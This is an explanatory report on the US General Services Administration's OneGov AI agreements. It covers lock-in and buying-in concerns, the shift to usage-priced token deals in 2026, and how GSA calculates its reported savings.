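Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, developed the lock-in argument in a March 2026 paper. Her argument begins with the price. A nominal cost "makes the transaction sound exciting and low risk", as FedScoop quoted her, but the larger costs come later. An agency that looks only at the first year will miss them. The offers work like loss leaders, products sold cheaply to attract customers who will spend more later.

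While the price is low, employees build the tool into their work and habits, and the agency may become less able to do the work itself. Tillipman accepts that this may not lock an agency into one product in the traditional, technical sense, but she expects people to stay because switching is a nuisance. She said in a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to delete the Claude account that held her projects.

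This dependence costs the agency money at renewal. The seller knows that leaving would disrupt the agency's work, so the agency's threat to leave carries less weight when they negotiate a new price. Tillipman wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Exit rights are also hard to obtain once the agency has adopted the tool.

She had made a similar point to ProPublica, which presented the White House Offer, Microsoft's earlier giveaway to the government, as a preview of what can follow from free technology. The comparison is limited because Microsoft was already the government's dominant supplier of office software, and no AI company had that position in 2025.

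### The buying-in rule

Tillipman draws on the Federal Acquisition Regulation's provision on buying-in. The regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* describes buying-in as an offer below anticipated costs from a company that expects to recover the loss, either by increasing the contract amount after the award, for example through overpriced changes, or by receiving follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

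The AI offers probably meet the first part of this definition. Unlike licensing ordinary software, running a chatbot uses computing power for every answer, so a dollar for thousands of users was almost certainly below cost. The second part is much harder to establish. A company may hope its trial users will later pay the normal commercial price without planning to charge an artificially high one, and neither Tillipman's published remarks nor the protests provide evidence of such a plan.

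Even a clear case of buying-in would not be illegal in itself. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) defines the practice under a heading about improper business practices but does not expressly forbid it. *Buying-in is Risky but Not Prohibited by FAR* (2015), a procurement blog post, explains this point. Under the FAR's *3.501 Buying-in*, contracting officers must take appropriate action to ensure that the contractor does not recover its losses through change orders or through follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis. The government should also seek a price commitment covering as much of the whole purchase as is practical, for instance through options with preset prices.

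Cost analysis, in which officials examine what a product costs to supply, is unlikely to help much here because agencies usually judge commercial software by its market price. A price commitment would be more useful, but GSA published none.

Tillipman's first proposed safeguard is a binding price for the period after the promotion. She also wants agencies to run the discounted period as a structured pilot with limits and to track how dependent they are becoming on the tool. For OneGov as a whole, she proposes that GSA require every company to publish its full terms in a uniform way, including what happens after the promotion, as a condition of taking part. A company that had to commit to a second-year price might be less willing to give away the first year. Publishing the terms would take little effort and would at least let agencies budget for renewal.

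### GSA's replies and the evidence

Josh Gruenbaum, then the FAS commissioner, had offered two counter-arguments before Tillipman's paper appeared. He told the Wall Street Journal that GSA liked having "strong competition and market tension" between the AI companies, Fortune reported. He also described the nominal price as a trial with no long-term commitment, according to The Decoder. On lock-in, GSA says that agencies remain free to choose their products and that makers still compete for individual orders.

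The evidence supports Tillipman most clearly on price. Agencies adopted the tools without a published second-year price, and the standard rates were hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for 1,000 users. In December 2025, four months into the first offers, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected the companies to base renewal prices on usage during the promotion. "I don't think it's going to be $1," he said.

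Her claim about dependence has much less evidence behind it. Nobody has published a measurement of what it would cost an agency to switch chatbots. There is better evidence that government employees want AI tools. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) cited a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees who used ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. A Thomson Reuters survey reported by FedScoop found that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Agencies' use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, before any of these offers, according to GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026). This suggests that agencies would find it hard to give up AI altogether but could still switch suppliers.

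GSA's best argument that it has bargaining power is therefore the number of suppliers. When the OpenAI and Anthropic offers expired, agencies could still get other chatbots for under a dollar. In November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI) listed Gemini at $0.47 until February 2027 and Grok and Perplexity at their original prices until March. GSA also negotiated a 50% discount on OpenAI's usage charges from October 2026, so the government had kept some leverage. Anthropic's dispute with the government in 2026 gave agencies another reason to have a second supplier.

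But a rival's low price helps an agency only if its staff could realistically switch. An agency is in a good position to bargain if it used the cheap period to try two or three chatbots and kept its documents and instructions in a form any of them could read. One that gave everybody the same tool for a year is closer to the case Tillipman describes. GSA's figures do not show how many agencies took each approach.

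## The usage-priced AI agreements of 2026 and the reported savings

On 27 February 2026, seven months before the Claude offer was due to expire, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traced the dispute to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It sued over the designation and Trump's order.

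An agency that obeyed the order could not use Claude at any OneGov price. Yet in late August, GSA's public list showed Claude as available to executive agencies, Congress and the courts, with the original expiry date of 30 September. The page does not show whether GSA had withdrawn the offer in the meantime or, if so, when it restored it. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was still going on in October, but that its relations with the rest of the government appeared solid.

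### The new terms

OpenAI was the first of the three chatbot makers to replace its offer. Its new agreement, announced on 10 September 2026, replaced the $1 price on 1 October and runs until 31 December 2028. Agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum purchase. Usage is measured in tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. OpenAI also waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user a month, according to its announcement *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which by OpenAI's count makes about 23 million people eligible.

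The agreement covers more than the old one did. It includes OpenAI's models and its programming agent, Codex, as well as ChatGPT Enterprise. Verified government bodies also get half off Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders, but pay the standard price for Daybreak Red, which is for more advanced work such as testing whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

Two limits on the discount are unclear. OpenAI applies it to "eligible first-party usage", which probably means usage that OpenAI itself supplies and bills. GSA says agencies can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, but agencies that use the models through another company's cloud may not get the full discount. GSA also describes the discount as "including" models in FedRAMP-authorised environments, which suggests that it also covers models outside them. But a document described in Fox Business' *Trump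 admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees* restricts access to authorised environments.

Buying directly from the vendor is a change from OneGov's first months. In September 2025, only two of the 13 companies with agreements, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, held their own Schedule contracts, and both also sold through resellers, according to Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025). OpenAI's agreement lets agencies buy directly or continue to use resellers.

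Anthropic took longer, first extending its old offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October, GSA announced a 40% discount on token use across Claude models, also with no minimum purchase. OpenAI's discount is larger but not necessarily cheaper, because each company sets its own token prices and two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task.

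Google has kept the flat price. GSA's August list showed the Gemini offer ending on 30 September. Google extended it to 15 November, then let it expire. Two days later, GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027. The terms are still $0.47 per agency, with 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The extension helps agencies' budgets in the short run but leaves them unable to plan for most of 2027. Google declined to comment on the extension.

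### From a flat fee to a meter

Consumption-based pricing charges an agency for how much its staff use the AI, while a flat fee depends on how many people have access, or just on whether the agency signed up. A model processes the question and any attached documents as tokens and generates its answer as tokens, and the maker charges for both. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and may reprocess its instructions, files and earlier results at each one, so it can easily use hundreds of times as many tokens as somebody asking a few questions.

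Take an agency with 1,000 employees. GSA and OpenAI announced a discount without giving a token price, so suppose that a million tokens normally cost $10, or $5 after the discount. (Makers usually charge different rates for reading and writing, so a single price is a simplification.) The usage figures are also illustrative:

- A light user gets through 20,000 tokens a day on chat. Over 230 working days that comes to 4.6 million tokens, which cost $23.
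- A heavy user runs agents that get through 5 million tokens a day. That comes to 1.15 billion tokens a year, which cost $5,750.

| Yearly bill | 1,000 light users | 900 light users and 100 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $1 offer | $1 | $1 |
| Earlier Schedule price of $191 per user | $191,000 | $191,000 |
| Half-price tokens | $23,000 | $595,700 |

The flat prices would not have covered everything in the last column, because OpenAI's $1 offer left out the API and charged extra for advanced models after 60 days. Under usage pricing, an agency whose staff only chat pays far more than a dollar, but only about an eighth of the old Schedule price. If a tenth of its staff start running agents, it pays three times the Schedule price, and those 100 people account for 97% of the bill. A different token price would change all the amounts in the last row by the same proportion.

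One clear advantage of metering over a per-user fee is that agencies pay nothing for unused accounts. GAO found in 2024 that agencies have long struggled to work out how many software licences they need, and without a licence fee they no longer have to guess.

Under usage-based pricing, buyers have to guess how much their staff will use the tools. Wilkinson reported a warning from the research firm Gartner that this pricing makes costs hard to predict, partly because AI makers are not open about how they calculate and bill token use. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, wrote that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". This is especially awkward for a federal agency, which generally has to set its budget long before it knows how its staff will use a new tool. An agency that spends its AI money by June has to find more or restrict access until the new fiscal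 year starts in October.

OpenAI offers agencies usage estimates, spending controls and guidance on managing costs. Agencies that set the controls should avoid unexpectedly large bills, but the controls limit spending by cutting off or slowing down work. Each agency places and pays for its own order, so one that underestimates its needs cannot rely on GSA to cover the difference.

The agreement's length partly addresses the complaint that the $1 offers came with no second-year price. MeriTalk reported that GSA officials had been trying to negotiate deals longer than a year. Agencies now know their OpenAI discount until the end of 2028. GSA calls this "stable, discounted pricing", but it has fixed only the percentage off OpenAI's token prices, which may rise or fall. Its announcement doesn't mention a cap on those prices, a guarantee that no other customer will get a better deal, a right to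 usage data, or a review after the first year. The agreement itself may contain such protections.

### GSA's contract terms for AI

The OpenAI agreement includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, which GSA says help safeguard government data. OpenAI separately promises not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers type in or get back.

GSA has had more trouble settling its standard AI clause. In March, Tillipman wrote that GSA had drafted a version extending the "any lawful" purpose rule to civilian contracts. Under that draft, an AI system could not refuse to produce an output or an analysis because of its maker's "discretionary policies". This was close to the demand that Anthropic had rejected at the Pentagon. GSA then revised the clause, but Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft,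 Nvidia and other companies still objected to its "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA's announcement of the OpenAI deal doesn't quote the terms that apply, and Wilkinson doesn't report whether Anthropic accepted a rule against refusals in October.

### What GSA counts as a saving

The reported savings grew slowly for most of 2026. GSA put them at $1.1 billion in April in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. They were $1.15 billion in May, according to Government Executive (2026), and GSA's deputy administrator gave the figure as $1.18 billion on 16 July, according to Edwards's *Mike Lynch* (2026). Four weeks later the total was $1.62 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). By 10 September it was $1.68 billion.

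The total rose by $80 million in three months and then by $440 million in one month. AI must account for a good part of the jump, because the AI savings reported in August were larger than the savings from all products reported in July. Agencies may have placed large orders, makers may have sent in their figures late, or GSA may have changed what it counts. The published remarks of GSA officials do not establish the cause.

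In April a GSA spokesperson explained to Washington Technology how the agency calculates savings. GSA matches purchase records in its own data systems to a catalogue of OneGov discounts. For each product, it subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it has no purchase records, it adds savings reported by the vendors. GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance".

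GSA's reported savings are the difference between what agencies paid and what the same products would have cost at list price, so they don't show whether agencies spent less. If an agency with no plans to buy a chatbot took ChatGPT for 1,000 people for a total of $1, its spending would rise by $1, but GSA would count a saving of almost $191,000.

When OneGov's reported savings stood at $800 million, two GSA officials acknowledged that the savings had come largely through cost avoidance, according to MeriTalk. GSA used stronger wording in the headline of its April announcement, which said that OneGov "saves taxpayers" $1.1 billion.

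The new agreements will make the savings figure even harder to interpret. GSA's method counts the discount from list price as savings, so at 50% off it would record a dollar saved for every dollar an agency spends on tokens. The agency with 100 heavy users in the example would add $595,700 to the reported savings in the same year its bill rose from $1 to $595,700.

GSA's figure may also omit some savings. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies might have used OneGov prices to bargain on their own contracts, which GSA does not count. Washington Technology noted that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov. Purchases through other agencies' contracts may be missing unless vendors report them.

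### Access and use

GSA says the AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The $1.4 billion in AI savings works out to $400 per employee, more than twice the $191 that ChatGPT Enterprise cost on the Schedule. Buying each employee one account at $191 would cost about $670 million.

GSA could have reached the higher figure in several ways. It may have compared some of the offers with products that cost more than ChatGPT Enterprise, or counted several products for the same person. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that staff at the personnel agency, OPM, have access to four AI tools, and counting the list price of each would raise the total. Some of the reported savings may come from related cloud services or from figures the makers supplied. GSA has not published enough detail to tell which explanation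 is right.

Access also doesn't guarantee use. Jamison reported that more than 70% of OPM's staff use large language models, but OPM is only one agency and may be unusually keen on them. OpenAI says that over a million government employees, including state and local employees, have access to ChatGPT. Only several thousand federal employees had tried GSA's own testing service, USAi, by May 2026, nine months after its launch.

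None of these figures shows how many of the 3.5 million people use the tools regularly. If GSA multiplies list prices by the number of people with access, someone who has never logged in adds as much to the reported savings as someone who uses a chatbot every day. Agencies might well have paid list price for the daily user, but probably not for the person who never logged in.

GSA's method of calculating savings leaves out any benefits to the work itself. OpenAI reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produced most initial reports for its literature reviews in under 30 minutes. The reviews had previously taken days or months. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but if such gains are common, they could matter more than the discounts.

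### Comparing the savings with the forecasts

Subtracting the AI savings from the total leaves about $280 million in savings from everything else over OneGov's first 17 months. GSA and the companies had forecast far more when they signed the deals, including $3.1 billion in one year from Microsoft and up to $2 billion over three years from Google Workspace.

The categories may not match, since GSA may have put Microsoft's free Copilot offer under AI. But even if all $1.68 billion had come from Microsoft, it would be only 54% of the Microsoft forecast, whose first year was almost over by September 2026. Google's three-year forecast has more time left.

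Low take-up is the most likely reason for the gap, though incomplete purchase records could explain some of it. Neither explanation suggests that the negotiated discounts were false, but the forecasts poorly predicted how agencies would use them.

### Whether anyone has checked

The *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* from GSA's independent inspector general includes an audit of OneGov's software work, to check whether GSA has set measurable targets and "accurately calculates reported savings estimates". The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, but the inspector general's *Audit Reports* show no such audit among those published from March to 10 November.

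One audit gives some reason for caution about the reported savings. In August the GSA Office of Inspector General found that the Federal Acquisition Service's processes for getting accurate product data are ineffective. Inconsistent manufacturer names and part numbers had affected pricing records, and two of the service's systems had low rates of complete pricing data, according to Jamison (2026), in *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems*. GSA's savings method relies on matching each purchase to the right product in a catalogue, so such errors could make the total too high or too low. However, the audit covered product data in general, and the systems it criticised may not be the ones GSA uses for OneGov.

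The inspector general also reported in November 2023 that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed from robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks.
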